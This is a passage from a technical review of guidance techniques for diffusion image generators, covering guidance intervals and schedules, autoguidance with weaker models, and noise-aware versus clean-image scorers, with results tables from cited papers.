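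CFG Rescale, an earlier method, shrinks the standard deviation of the prediction after applying CFG, which corrects the prediction's size but not its direction. In example images from Stable Diffusion XL, Sadat and colleagues found that it left much more saturation than APG, so size may not be the whole problem. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) adds APG's projection to a method that already splits guidance by frequency and reports more realistic colours and fewer artefacts, so the frequency split had not made the projection redundant.

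A more direct experiment would remove the parallel part only from the low frequencies in one run and only from the high frequencies in another. A third run would remove only the low frequencies of the orthogonal part. If oversaturation comes from the parallel part, the third run should remain oversaturated, but if it comes from low frequencies in any direction, the colours should improve. Another run could apply ordinary CFG and then rescale the estimate to the length of x̂_c, which would isolate the effect of the norm. Each of these changes also weakens guidance, which reduces saturation by itself, so each run would need its own weight, chosen to give the same match with the prompt.

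## Guiding only at middle noise levels

Clipping, projection and rescaling change the guidance update at each step. Another remedy is to vary the weight with the noise level, because the same weight has different effects early and late in sampling.

### What guidance changes at each stage

At high noise, the unconditional denoised estimate is close to the average of all training images, and the conditional estimate is close to the average image for the prompt. The guidance update therefore points roughly from the overall average to the prompt's average, as *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) explains. For a given prompt, this direction is nearly the same for every starting noise, so guidance pushes all samples nearly the same way.

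That push can almost eliminate the rarer kinds of image within a class. Suppose 30% of a class has the value −1 and 70% has the value 3, so the class mean is 1.8. The whole dataset follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance as the class. At γ = 5, guidance at high noise pulls samples towards 5 × 1.8 = 9, far beyond both groups. If we use exact scores, with γ = 5 while σ falls from 80 to 4 and γ = 1 after that, about 2% of samples end at −1 instead of 30%.

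*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analysed this effect for classes made up of Gaussian clusters. At middle noise levels, samples separate into clusters. For two clusters, the paper proved that samples in a certain region reach the rarer cluster at every guidance weight. The rarer cluster loses samples mainly because guidance at high noise has already moved most of them away from this region.

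At low noise, their theory predicts that guidance draws samples within a cluster closer together, so fine details vary less. This prediction assumes the unconditional distribution is a single broad Gaussian, which keeps the conditional and unconditional scores different until the end of sampling. If the unconditional model instead covers the class in detail, guidance weakens once the image clearly shows its subject.

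*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* tested guidance on real models in only one range of noise levels at a time. Guidance at high noise changed the layout most. At middle noise it moved the content towards the prompt while keeping more of the layout, and at low noise it mainly changed local details. In one example, the prompt was for four cups. With a constant γ = 9, an ambiguous dark patch became a fifth cup early on, and later steps refined the cup instead of removing it. A schedule with weaker early guidance produced four cups. Committing to content early is also a problem for text models that fill in masked tokens.

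A constant weight also has a stronger effect at high noise than it appears to. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* derived a formula for the guided distribution in which each moment's contribution is multiplied by γ − 1 and by the rate at which the noising process adds noise at that moment. In a standard process, that rate is about 200 times larger at the high-noise end than at the low-noise end.

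The paper illustrated the consequences using exact scores for a distribution over ten points on a circle. Four of the points were equally likely, and each was twice as likely as any of the other six. With a constant guidance weight of γ = 9, the least common of these four points received 10% as many samples as the most common. A schedule with the same average weight but less guidance at high noise raised that ratio to 81%.

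### The limited interval

Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, proposed guiding only between two noise levels:

weight at noise level σ = γ if σ_lo < σ ≤ σ_hi, and 1 otherwise

Outside the interval, the sampler needs only the conditional prediction, which saves computation. Both ends of the interval should fall on boundaries between sampling steps, so that the weight stays constant within each step.

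Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels with EDM2-S, the much larger EDM2-XXL, and DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based diffusion model. For each model, they searched over the weight and both ends of the interval to find the lowest FID.

| Model | FID, constant weight | Best constant γ | FID, interval | Best γ in interval | Interval (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.4 | 1.68 | 2.1 | 0.28 to 2.90 |
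| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.2 | 1.40 | 2.0 | 0.19 to 1.61 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 1.5 | 2.40 | 2.5 | 0.34 to 1.02 |

These results used 32 sampling steps for EDM2 and 250 for DiT. Halving or doubling the number of steps did not change the best interval for EDM2-S. Guiding only within that interval lowered FID from 2.49 to 1.84 with 16 steps and from 2.27 to 1.70 with 64.

The best weight inside the interval is higher than the best constant weight, but it applies to far fewer steps. EDM2-XXL used guidance in only 6 of its 32 steps. The excess weight γ − 1, summed over all steps, is 6.0 for the interval and 6.4 for the best constant weight, so the improvement for this model comes from where the guidance acts, not from a larger total. The interval also made FID much less sensitive to the exact weight. It improved recall with little effect on precision, so the gain was mostly in variety.

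Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then moved one end of the guidance interval at a time, keeping the other end and the weight at their best values. Raising the upper end above the middle noise levels worsened FID because guidance removed variety. Lowering it too far also worsened FID because too little guidance remained. The lower end mattered much less, and they could switch guidance off at most low noise levels without losing quality.

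Several smooth weightings, with less guidance towards the ends of the interval, did no better than switching guidance on and off. Tests that changed guidance at only one step consistently underestimated its harm, which suggests the harm builds up over consecutive steps.

For Stable Diffusion XL, the settings were chosen by eye. Guidance was applied only between σ = 0.28 and σ = 5.42, which covered half of the 32 steps, with a weight of γ = 16. This preserved much of the variety, reduced oversaturation and made sampling over 20% faster. Raising the upper limit simplified the compositions and oversaturated the colours, while lowering it too far made the images cluttered and the colours bland. Too large a weight could cause oversaturation even when guidance was limited to the interval.

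### Schedules that keep rising

Wang, Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers*, recommend starting with weak guidance and increasing it until the end. They compared six schedules with the same average weight on CIFAR-10. The two rising schedules did better than a constant weight, and the two falling ones did significantly worse. The other two, one with a peak halfway through and one with a trough, differed only marginally from the constant weight.

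On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they report that rising schedules lowered FID by 2.71, or 17%, compared with the default weight (γ = 8.5 in their formula). In a user study, over 60% of participants found images from the rising schedules more realistic and closer to the prompt, and about 80% found them more diverse.

Both groups favour weaker guidance at high noise, so their main disagreement is about low noise. Wang and colleagues either removed guidance from the last part of sampling or multiplied the excess weight there by 1.5:

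| Change on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FID at γ = 9 | FID at γ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.78 | 19.03 |
| No guidance in the final 10% | 17.61 | 19.94 |
| No guidance in the final 30% | 19.18 | 21.65 |
| Stronger guidance in the final 10% | 16.75 | 18.39 |
| Stronger guidance in the final 30% | 16.24 | 18.23 |

These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. With this model's standard noise levels, the final 30% of steps begin at about σ = 0.83, while the guidance interval for Stable Diffusion XL extends down to 0.28. Turning off guidance for the final 30% of steps therefore removes it at noise levels where Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept it. Wang and colleagues also left early guidance at full strength in this test, so the samples had already lost variety.

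The results still partly disagree, because removing guidance from only the final 10% of sampling, which begins at about σ = 0.34, worsened FID by 0.8 to 0.9. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues judged Stable Diffusion XL by eye and may have missed small losses of detail that affect FID.

The two groups also disagree about changing the guidance weight gradually. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues found that switching off early guidance worked better than a constant weight but worse than a rising schedule, though they did not tune both ends of an interval for this comparison. They also found that too little early guidance can cause structural errors, such as a person with three legs. To avoid this, their *clamped* schedules keep the weight at or above a chosen minimum.

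In *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026) tuned each approach and then compared them on two text-to-image models of their own, with a constant weight of γ = 8.5 as the baseline.

| Schedule | FID, smaller model | FID, larger model | CLIP score, smaller model | CLIP score, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 29.73 | 31.11 | 0.3044 | 0.3063 |
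| Interval | 25.57 | 24.95 | 0.3032 | 0.3042 |
| Clamped linear | 26.38 | 27.14 | 0.3038 | 0.3055 |

The interval had the best FID. The constant weight matched the captions best, followed by the clamped schedule and then the interval, though the differences in CLIP score were small.

Jin, Shi and Gu tested a third shape, which rises to a peak in the middle and then falls. At γ = 9 with 20 network evaluations, the interval had a better FID than this schedule (25.4 against 28.5) but a worse ImageReward score (0.86 against 1.05). A constant weight did worse than both, with an FID of 29.1 and an ImageReward score of 0.82. Smooth weightings failed in the tests by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, but these results show that they do not fail on every model and measure.

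An interval can also do worse than a constant weight. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* tested one on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight steps, raising the weight inside the interval to keep the average the same. At an average γ of 3, the interval improved FID from 74.4 to 72.5. At an average of 15, the weight inside the interval was about 24, and FID worsened from 71.6 to 86.6. The paper's smooth schedule, which peaks at middle noise levels, had an FID of 70.6 and much less saturation. The test shows that concentrating too much guidance in a few steps can degrade samples, but the interval was fixed in advance, so a tuned one might do better.

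### Intervals in recent image models

Papers from 2025 and 2026 on ImageNet models often tune a guidance interval along with the weight. *Unlocking the Potential of Contrastive Regularization for Diffusion Transformer Training* (2026) reproduces a sweep for REPA, a training method that aligns a diffusion model's internal features with those of a pretrained vision network. The results below are for γ = 2.0 and a guidance interval whose lower end is at zero noise. Time t is the share of noise in the mixture of image and noise, which corresponds to σ = t/(1 − t).

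| Upper end t | σ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 291 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.65 | 1.9 | 1.44 | 309 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 1.48 | 324 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.78 | 346 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 2.23 | 361 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Extending guidance to higher noise raised precision and the Inception Score but lowered recall, much as a larger weight does. The sweep also tried lower weights with an upper end of 0.70, and one of these, γ = 1.8, gave REPA its best FID, 1.42. The best upper end for the paper's own model was close to this, at 0.675, so an interval can carry over approximately between similar models trained on the same data.

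Guiding only at middle noise levels works less well in other cases. The best settings for *PixelDiT* (2025) changed during training. After 80 epochs, its best FID came from γ = 3.25 with guidance from t = 0.10 to 1.00, and narrowing the interval did not help. After 320 epochs, the best settings were γ = 2.75 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.90. The text-to-image models that Pokle and colleagues tested did best with a wide interval, from about σ = 0.11 to σ = 9. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion XL needs a wider interval than ImageNet models because its training data are more varied.

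Rising schedules also have to be tuned for each model. Wang and colleagues got their best results with a minimum γ of 3 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 5 for Stable Diffusion XL and 1.5 for Stable Diffusion 3. Learning the schedule avoids the manual search but requires training for each model. On ImageNet, the schedule learned in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* reached an FID of 1.45, compared with 1.40 for a hand-tuned interval and 1.83 for the best constant weight.

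The best interval also depends on the kind of guidance. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) extrapolates from a prediction made partway through the network to its final prediction. This guidance worked best at high and middle noise levels and was unnecessary at low ones.

### Choosing the two ends

Because the lower end has little effect, one can tune the ends separately. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend setting the lower end to zero and finding the best upper end first. One can then raise the lower end to save computation, stopping before quality drops. They suggest 5,000 images per FID measurement for a first search instead of the usual 50,000. FID depends on the number of images, so a search should use the same number for every setting.

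The best interval and weight depend on the measure used to tune them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tuned EDM2 with a variant of FID that uses features from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. The best interval for both models moved up to σ = 0.60 to 5.00, and the best weights rose to 3.2 for EDM2-S and 2.9 for EDM2-XXL.

For text-to-image models, it also helps to compare images made from the same prompts and starting noise. Repeated layouts and strong colours suggest that the interval's upper end is too high, while clutter or errors in anatomy suggest that it is too low. A narrower interval usually needs a higher weight, so the weight needs retuning when the interval changes.

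Noise levels are safer than step numbers for recording an interval, because the noise level at a given step changes with the total number of steps. Time values can also be ambiguous, since some papers put pure noise at t = 1 and others at t = 0. For example, REPA's guidance from t = 0 to 0.7 and the shortcut model's guidance from t = 0.3 to 1 both start at σ ≈ 2.3. Values of σ are comparable between models only if the models scale their images or latents in the same way.

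## Guiding with a weaker version of the same model

Limiting CFG to middle noise levels changes when it pushes a sample, but the push still points away from the unconditional prediction. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, replaced that prediction. Their method, *autoguidance*, extrapolates from a weaker version of the model that receives the same label or caption:

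x̂_γ = x̂_weak + γ(x̂_strong − x̂_weak)

The weak model is smaller than the strong one, less trained, or both. As before, γ = 1 gives plain conditional sampling.

### Why the unconditional model helps at all

Autoguidance grew out of the question of why CFG improves image quality as well as making images match their labels. An unconditional model has a harder task than a conditional one because it has to cover every class, and it usually gets only a small share of the training. EDM2-S, for example, has an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without them. Moving a sample away from the unconditional prediction therefore moves it towards its class and also away from the mistakes of a worse model.

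Karras and colleagues argue that models typically make these mistakes by learning too wide a distribution. Training heavily penalizes a model for giving real images too little density, so a network of limited capacity spreads its density too widely, and malformed images come from the edges. A weaker network learns an even wider distribution, so the ratio of the strong model's density to the weak one's tends to fall with distance from the data. Guidance follows the gradient of the logarithm of this ratio, so it mostly pushes samples towards the data.

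They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane, each shaped like a branching tree. Without guidance, a small network scattered many points outside the branches. CFG at γ = 4 removed the stray points but also emptied whole branches near the other class. Autoguidance at γ = 3 pulled the points in and kept all the branches. Its weak model had half as many features per layer and an eighth of the training. Simply lengthening the score by 40% worked less well because it left the outer branches empty.

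### How shared errors cancel

Suppose that the strong model's prediction has an error e, and that the weak model's error points in the same direction but is k times as large. The error of the guided prediction is then

γe − (γ − 1)ke = e × (γ − (γ − 1)k)

The table gives the remaining error as a multiple of e. A negative number means that guidance has reversed the error.

| γ | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
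|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2 | −5 |

The error vanishes at γ = k/(k − 1). For k = 2, that is γ = 2. At γ = 3 the error is back to its original size but in the opposite direction, and at γ = 4 it is twice that size. A very poor weak model makes the result sensitive to the weight. A weak model that is almost as good as the strong one has little effect, and at k = 1.1 the weight would have to be 11 to cancel the error completely.

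Guidance cancels only the errors that both models share. If the weak model makes mistakes of its own, guidance multiplies them by γ − 1, much as CFG amplifies independent errors. Karras and colleagues note that two separately trained networks also differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so the gap in quality has to be large enough to outweigh these random differences.

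The same arithmetic applies to the width of a distribution. Let the true class be N(2, 1), and suppose the strong model learns N(2, 1.2) and the weak one N(2, 1.44). With a deterministic sampler, the guided samples have variance

1.2^γ / 1.44^(γ−1) = 1.2^(2−γ)

This equals 1, the correct value, at γ = 2. It falls to 0.69 at γ = 4 and 0.37 at γ = 7.5, so strong autoguidance also removes variety. But the mean stays at 2 at every weight because both models are centred on the class. In the earlier example, CFG moved the mean to 4.80 at γ = 7.5.

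### Experiments with deliberate corruption

Karras and colleagues tested the idea of shared errors by damaging a good model in a known way. They started from EDM2-S on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, which has an FID of 2.56, and made two damaged copies, one worse than the other. They used the worse copy to guide the better one. In one experiment, they damaged the copies with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's internal values. In the other, they added noise to the input and gave the network the new noise level.

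| Damage | Better copy | FID | Worse copy | FID | Best FID with guidance | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 5% | 4.98 | 10% | 15.00 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| Extra input noise | 10% | 3.96 | 20% | 9.73 | 2.56 | 2.00 |

Guidance undid almost all the damage in both cases, as measured by FID. If doubling the corruption doubles the error, the best weight under the rule above is 2, which matches the input-noise experiment. The best weight in the dropout experiment was 2.25, which would correspond to k = 1.8. This is plausible because doubling the dropout rate need not exactly double the error. However, FID does not directly measure prediction error, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

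The rule may also explain why FID returned to the original model's level but went no lower. Both copies inherit that model's errors at roughly equal size, and guidance leaves identical errors unchanged.

When one copy had dropout and the other had input noise, guidance did not help at any weight, so the best choice was γ = 1, which uses the less damaged copy alone. One would expect this if the two errors point in unrelated directions, because subtracting one would not reduce the other.

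### Results on ImageNet

A real model's errors come largely from limited capacity and limited training, so Karras and colleagues weakened the guiding model in those two ways. For EDM2-S they used the next smaller size, XS, with a sixteenth of the training. These are the best FIDs they report for each method:

| Model | No guidance | CFG | CFG in an interval | Autoguidance | γ for autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
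| EDM2-S, 512 pixels | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 2.10 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 pixels | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| EDM2-S, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 1.48 | – | 1.01 | 1.70 |
| EDM2-S, 512 pixels, no labels | 11.67 | – | – | 3.86 | 2.85 |

Autoguidance also did best on the variant of FID that uses DINOv2 features. CFG cannot be used for the setting in the last row, because it needs a condition to remove.

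Part of the advantage comes from tuning. The search covered the size and training time of the weak model, the guidance weight, and the length of the running average of each model's weights during training. When both models had to use the same averaging length, FID for EDM2-S was 1.53 instead of 1.34, which is still better than the 1.68 of a tuned interval.

Shortening the weak model's training mattered more than shrinking its network. Guiding with a full-sized model trained for a short time gave an FID of 1.51, while guiding with a smaller, fully trained model gave 2.13. A network two sizes smaller made the result too sensitive to the guidance weight, which fits the steep column for k = 3. Training the weak model on less data did not help, and neither did guiding a quantized model (one with its weights stored at low precision) with a more coarsely quantized copy.

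### Image quality without a stronger pull towards the prompt

In CFG, the difference between the two predictions includes a push towards a typical picture of the class. In autoguidance both models aim at the same class, and this part of the difference mostly cancels. What remains is largely the difference in accuracy. A user can then raise image quality with one weight and agreement with the prompt with another:

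x̂ = x̂_strong + (γ_q − 1)(x̂_strong − x̂_weak) + (γ_p − 1)(x̂_strong − x̂_u)

Here γ_q is the weight for autoguidance and γ_p the weight for CFG. Karras and colleagues tried such blends on DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that comes in several sizes. In their examples, CFG simplified the picture's style and layout, while autoguidance improved the picture and kept more of its complexity. The two effects probably overlap somewhat, since a weaker model may also follow captions less well, in which case guiding away from it slightly strengthens the caption's influence.

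They supported the claim about variety with FID and example images and left precision and recall for later work. Razavi and colleagues later reported both for an ImageNet model trained for 80 epochs. Autoguidance at γ = 1.4 improved FID from 3.25 to 2.26, while precision stayed at about 0.82 and recall at about 0.57. But *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found that autoguidance improved precision and might lower recall when generating the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. So autoguidance can still reduce variety, as the bell-curve example suggests.

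### Costs and failure at high weights

Autoguidance needs a second model. Training it added about 3.6% to the training compute for EDM2-S and 11% for EDM2-XXL, and each sampling step has to run both networks. For people who did not train the main model, the greater obstacle is that developers rarely publish early checkpoints of large image generators. Even with DeepFloyd IF, Karras and colleagues had a smaller model to guide with but not one that had been trained less. Developers may also change the training data partway through, in which case an early checkpoint would have been trained on a different distribution.

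High weights still damage images. At γ = 4, both CFG and autoguidance produced oversaturated colours and other artefacts on ImageNet, although autoguidance kept much more variety. Cancellation can explain part of this, because past the best weight, guidance continues to correct for an error that has already gone and so adds the weak model's error in reverse.

### Weak predictions from a single model

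Several later methods get the weak prediction from the main model itself. They differ in what they remove from the model, and the corruption experiments suggest that this choice should matter a great deal.

Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, run EDM2-S a second time at each step with 10% dropout. They argue that the two predictions must have compatible errors because they come from the same weights. Their results do not support this. At γ = 3, FID was 2.57, compared with 2.56 without guidance, and the DINOv2 variant of FID worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. The method needs no extra training, but it doubles the computation needed for sampling.

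The arithmetic shows the problem. If the model's own error is e and dropout adds a further error u, then the guided error is

γe − (γ − 1)(e + u) = e − (γ − 1)u

The original error remains in full, and at γ = 3 guidance adds the dropout error at twice its size. This can help only if u points the same way as e. Gu and Hou searched only weights from γ = 2 to γ = 4, so a smaller weight might do less harm.

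Skipping whole layers has worked somewhat better. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) skips a few randomly chosen blocks of the network and adds the resulting difference in output to ordinary CFG. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this raised the average HPSv2.1 preference score from 30.8 to 31.6, with about 40% more computation. On an ImageNet model, the reported FID was 2.03, compared with 2.15 for CFG. The benefit is small and disappears when too many blocks are skipped. An aesthetic score rose from 4.618 to 4.652 with one of 24 blocks skipped, but was 4.616 with three skipped and 4.531 with four. Too large a weight on the extra term also lowered quality.

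*Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* instead trains an additional output partway through the network, so the weak prediction uses only the earlier blocks and takes almost no extra compute. On a small ImageNet model with 12 blocks, guiding with an output after block 4 lowered FID from 30.6 to 19.0 at γ = 1.5. An output after block 10 lowered it only from 36.4 to 35.6, presumably because the two predictions were too similar. With the output after block 4, FID was lowest at γ = 1.9, where it was 17.4, and rose to 18.5 at γ = 2.3.

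That method requires training the whole model with the extra output. In *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead attach a small output network to a finished model and train only that network, on images the model generated. This takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Combined with CFG, it improved the FID of one large model from 1.86 to 1.67. In a smaller model, a prediction from the fourth layer had 99.5% of the final prediction's power at low frequencies but only 87.7% at high ones, so guidance mainly amplified fine detail.

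In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a method that targets detail directly and needs no training. They found that a few internal channels with unusually large values carry much of the fine texture, and they suppress those channels to make the weak prediction. On Stable Diffusion 3, their method scored higher than CFG on an aesthetic measure (6.01 against 5.80), but CFG matched the prompt better. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes the weak prediction by removing only a compact learned summary of the noisy image. Both predictions share the rest of the network, which leaves fewer accidental differences for the guidance weight to amplify.

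Results from text models are harder to explain by shared errors. In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) used earlier checkpoints to guide diffusion models that generate a whole passage at once. Only very early checkpoints, which still repeated the same phrases, worked. Later checkpoints, which resembled the main model more closely, made the guidance too strong and the text collapsed. Cancellation alone would predict the opposite, since a weak model with k close to 1 should make guidance gentler. Dilip and colleagues propose that guidance helps here by steering text away from repetition, but they describe the mechanism of autoguidance as poorly understood.

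Their own method computes the weak prediction from an early layer of the model, using a small added network. On the largest model of one type that they tested, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another language model, from 38 to 23 at the same diversity of words. A small network applied to the larger model's first layer guided it well, but a separately trained one-layer model could barely guide it.

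## Scorers trained on noisy inputs and scorers trained on clean ones

CFG and autoguidance need no outside scorer, but steering towards something the prior was not trained to condition on, such as a particular person's face, usually requires one. Most scorers are trained on clean images, but the image is still noisy during sampling. A *noise-aware scorer* is trained on images at every noise level that occurs during sampling. A *noise-unaware scorer*, trained only on clean images, is much easier to obtain because many are free to download, but its gradients are less reliable.

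### The exact guidance term

Suppose we want samples from the tilted distribution p(x) exp(λr(x)), where r is a reward. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived what guidance must add to the prior's score at each noise level:

∇ log E[exp(λr(x)) | z]

The expectation E runs over all the clean images x that could lie behind the noisy image z, weighted by their probability given z.

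The proof starts from the density of the noised tilted distribution at z, which is proportional to the integral of p(x) exp(λr(x)) p(z | x) over all clean images x. By Bayes' rule, p(x) p(z | x) equals p_σ(z) p(x | z), so the integral is p_σ(z) times E[exp(λr(x)) | z]. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the prior's score plus the term above.

Exact guidance takes the exponential before the average, and this order affects the result. In the earlier example, the data are −1 and +1, equally common. With a reward of 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, the table compares exact guidance with the gradient of λ times the average reward, at σ = 1 and λ = 10.

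| Noisy value z | Probability of +1 | Exact guidance | Gradient of λ × average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 3.93 |

Exact guidance is strong while the rewarded outcome is possible but unlikely, and weakens once that outcome is likely. Guidance from the average reward is too weak at z = −2 and about seven times too strong at z = 0.5. At λ = 1 the two values for z = 0.5 are much closer, 0.30 and 0.39, so the error grows with the reward scale.

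### Approximations to the exact term

For real images the expectation covers everything the prior might produce, so samplers have to approximate it.

| Approach | What the sampler follows the gradient of |
|---|---|
| Noise-aware classifier | γ × log of the average label probability |
| Noise-aware reward model trained with squared error | λ × average reward |
| Clean-image scorer applied to the noisy image | λ × r(z) |
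| Clean-image scorer applied to the denoised estimate | λ × r(average x) |

A perfectly trained noise-aware classifier outputs p(c | z), the average of p(c | x) over the clean images x that could have produced the noisy input z. Its gradient is therefore exact at γ = 1. At larger weights, the exact gradient would use the average of p(c | x)^γ, but classifier guidance uses the average of p(c | x), raised to the power γ. This error comes from tilting after noising, and it makes guidance overshoot even with perfect models.

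The usual way of training a noise-aware reward model doesn't give the exact term, even at λ = 1. The model learns to predict the clean image's reward from the noised image, and with a squared-error loss the best prediction is the average reward. Lu and colleagues replaced this loss with a comparison between images, in which the network takes a batch of noised images and learns to predict each one's share of the batch's total exp(λr). With unlimited data and capacity, the network's gradient equals the exact term. In two-dimensional tests, this method sampled more accurately than the squared-error and denoised-estimate approximations, most clearly at large λ. On ImageNet, a version for class labels performed about as well as Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, with an FID of 3.17 against 2.97 at 128 pixels. This fits the theory, because ordinary classifier training already targets the right quantity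 when the reward is a label's log-probability.

Applying a clean-image scorer directly to z is the simplest approach and the least accurate. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to predict whether a face in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is labelled "female". Its accuracy on noised photographs fell to chance before the noising process was a quarter complete.

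The usual solution, called *training-free guidance*, is to score the denoised estimate. A well-known version is *universal guidance* (Bansal et al., 2023). This method uses the reward of the average outcome rather than the average reward over outcomes. Suppose the reward in the example is x², so that −1 and +1 both earn 1. Both outcomes are equally good, so exact guidance is zero. But at z = 0.5 and σ = 1, the denoised estimate is 0.46, whose reward is only 0.21. Following the gradient then pushes z away from zero with a strength of 0.73λ, which corrects a blur that the remaining sampling steps would have removed anyway.

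Because the estimate depends on z, the scorer's gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model. With an exact denoiser, this multiplies the gradient by the covariance of x given z, divided by σ². Guidance therefore shrinks in directions where all the plausible clean images agree, which filters out some changes that are impossible under the prior. Vaeth and colleagues point out that passing the gradient back through the model also requires much more memory.

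### Blurred estimates are unfamiliar inputs

Scoring the denoised estimate avoids the noise, but the estimate is blurry because it is an average. A scorer trained on photographs may respond to it unpredictably, because no photograph looks like an average of thousands of faces.

In *ExpertGen*, Shi and Fu (2025) collected the denoised estimates for ten people along 30-step sampling paths and compared the features that a face-analysis network extracted from them. Most estimates grouped by person, but many early ones from different people fell into a single mixed cluster. A gradient computed from an estimate in that cluster contains little information about whose face the image should show.

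Shi and Fu's remedy was to sharpen the estimates with a *consistency model*, which learns to map every noisy image along a sampling path to the same clean image. Its early estimates therefore look more like photographs. Measured by FID, its estimates after 30% of the steps were about as good as an ordinary diffusion model's after 70%. They then used face scorers to guide Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without this change.

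| Method | Identity similarity | Attribute accuracy | Age error (years) | Face-layout accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.00 | 0.23 | 16.2 | 0.62 |
| Text prompt only | 0.00 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 0.70 |
| Universal guidance | 0.18 | 0.63 | 6.1 | 0.46 |
| ExpertGen | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 0.77 |

Universal guidance matched the requested face layout less well than no guidance. ExpertGen did best on every task, but sharper estimates are not the only difference. It also uses a text prompt instead of the scorer in the earliest steps and clips large gradients. All four measures come from face-analysis networks, so they may not reveal images that score well because of such networks' errors. A sharp estimate is also only one possible outcome, and relying on it alone introduces its own bias.

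### Why noise makes a scorer smoother

An *adversarial gradient* is a direction that raises a scorer's output without adding what the scorer is meant to detect. Shen and colleagues argue that noise-aware scorers are naturally less vulnerable to these gradients because averaging over noise limits how sharply their output can respond to tiny changes in the pixels.

Let ℓ be a scorer's loss, with values between −C and C, and average it over noise of size σ:

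L(z) = E[ℓ(z + σε)]

The gradient of L is E[ℓ(z + σε) ε]/σ. The component of ε in any single direction is a standard normal variable with a mean absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.8, so the slope of L can never exceed 0.8C/σ, however jagged ℓ is. For C = 1, the limit is 0.8 at σ = 1 but 80 at σ = 0.01. Noise therefore limits the slope tightly early in sampling, when σ is large, but very little in the final steps.

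For example, a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold has an infinite slope there, but averaging it over Gaussian noise with σ = 1 reduces the steepest slope to about 0.4.

The bound doesn't apply directly to a trained noise-aware classifier, which estimates the probability of a label given z rather than a clean classifier's loss averaged over added noise. The usual classification loss also has no upper limit. There is still a related reason to expect smoothness. The exact gradient of log p(c | z) is the average clean image for the label, given z, minus the average over all labels, with the difference divided by σ². Pixel values are bounded, so this difference is too. The correct gradient is therefore well behaved at high noise, but a trained classifier may not learn it.

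To see what different classifiers' gradients contain, Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 gradient steps towards the classes "cock" and "goldfinch", without a diffusion model. The noise-aware classifier and a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks both produced pictures that resembled the birds. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on clean photographs, produced patterns with no recognisable bird. The test covered only two classes, but it isolates the scorer's contribution because there was no prior to repair the images.

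With a prior, the same weakness can be harder to notice. Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird" and recorded the classifier's loss at every step. For comparison, they computed its loss on 100 real photographs of the class. During sampling, the loss fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly. It reached a low level even for a sample that failed to show the bird.

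Under certain smoothness conditions, training-free guidance provably lowers the loss late in sampling, which helps explain why the method often works. But the sampler also needs more steps to follow steeper gradients accurately.

### CLIP guidance and GLIDE

CLIP has an image encoder and a caption encoder, trained so that the dot product of their encodings is large when the image and caption belong together. *CLIP guidance* adds the gradient of this dot product to the sampling step in place of a classifier's gradient.

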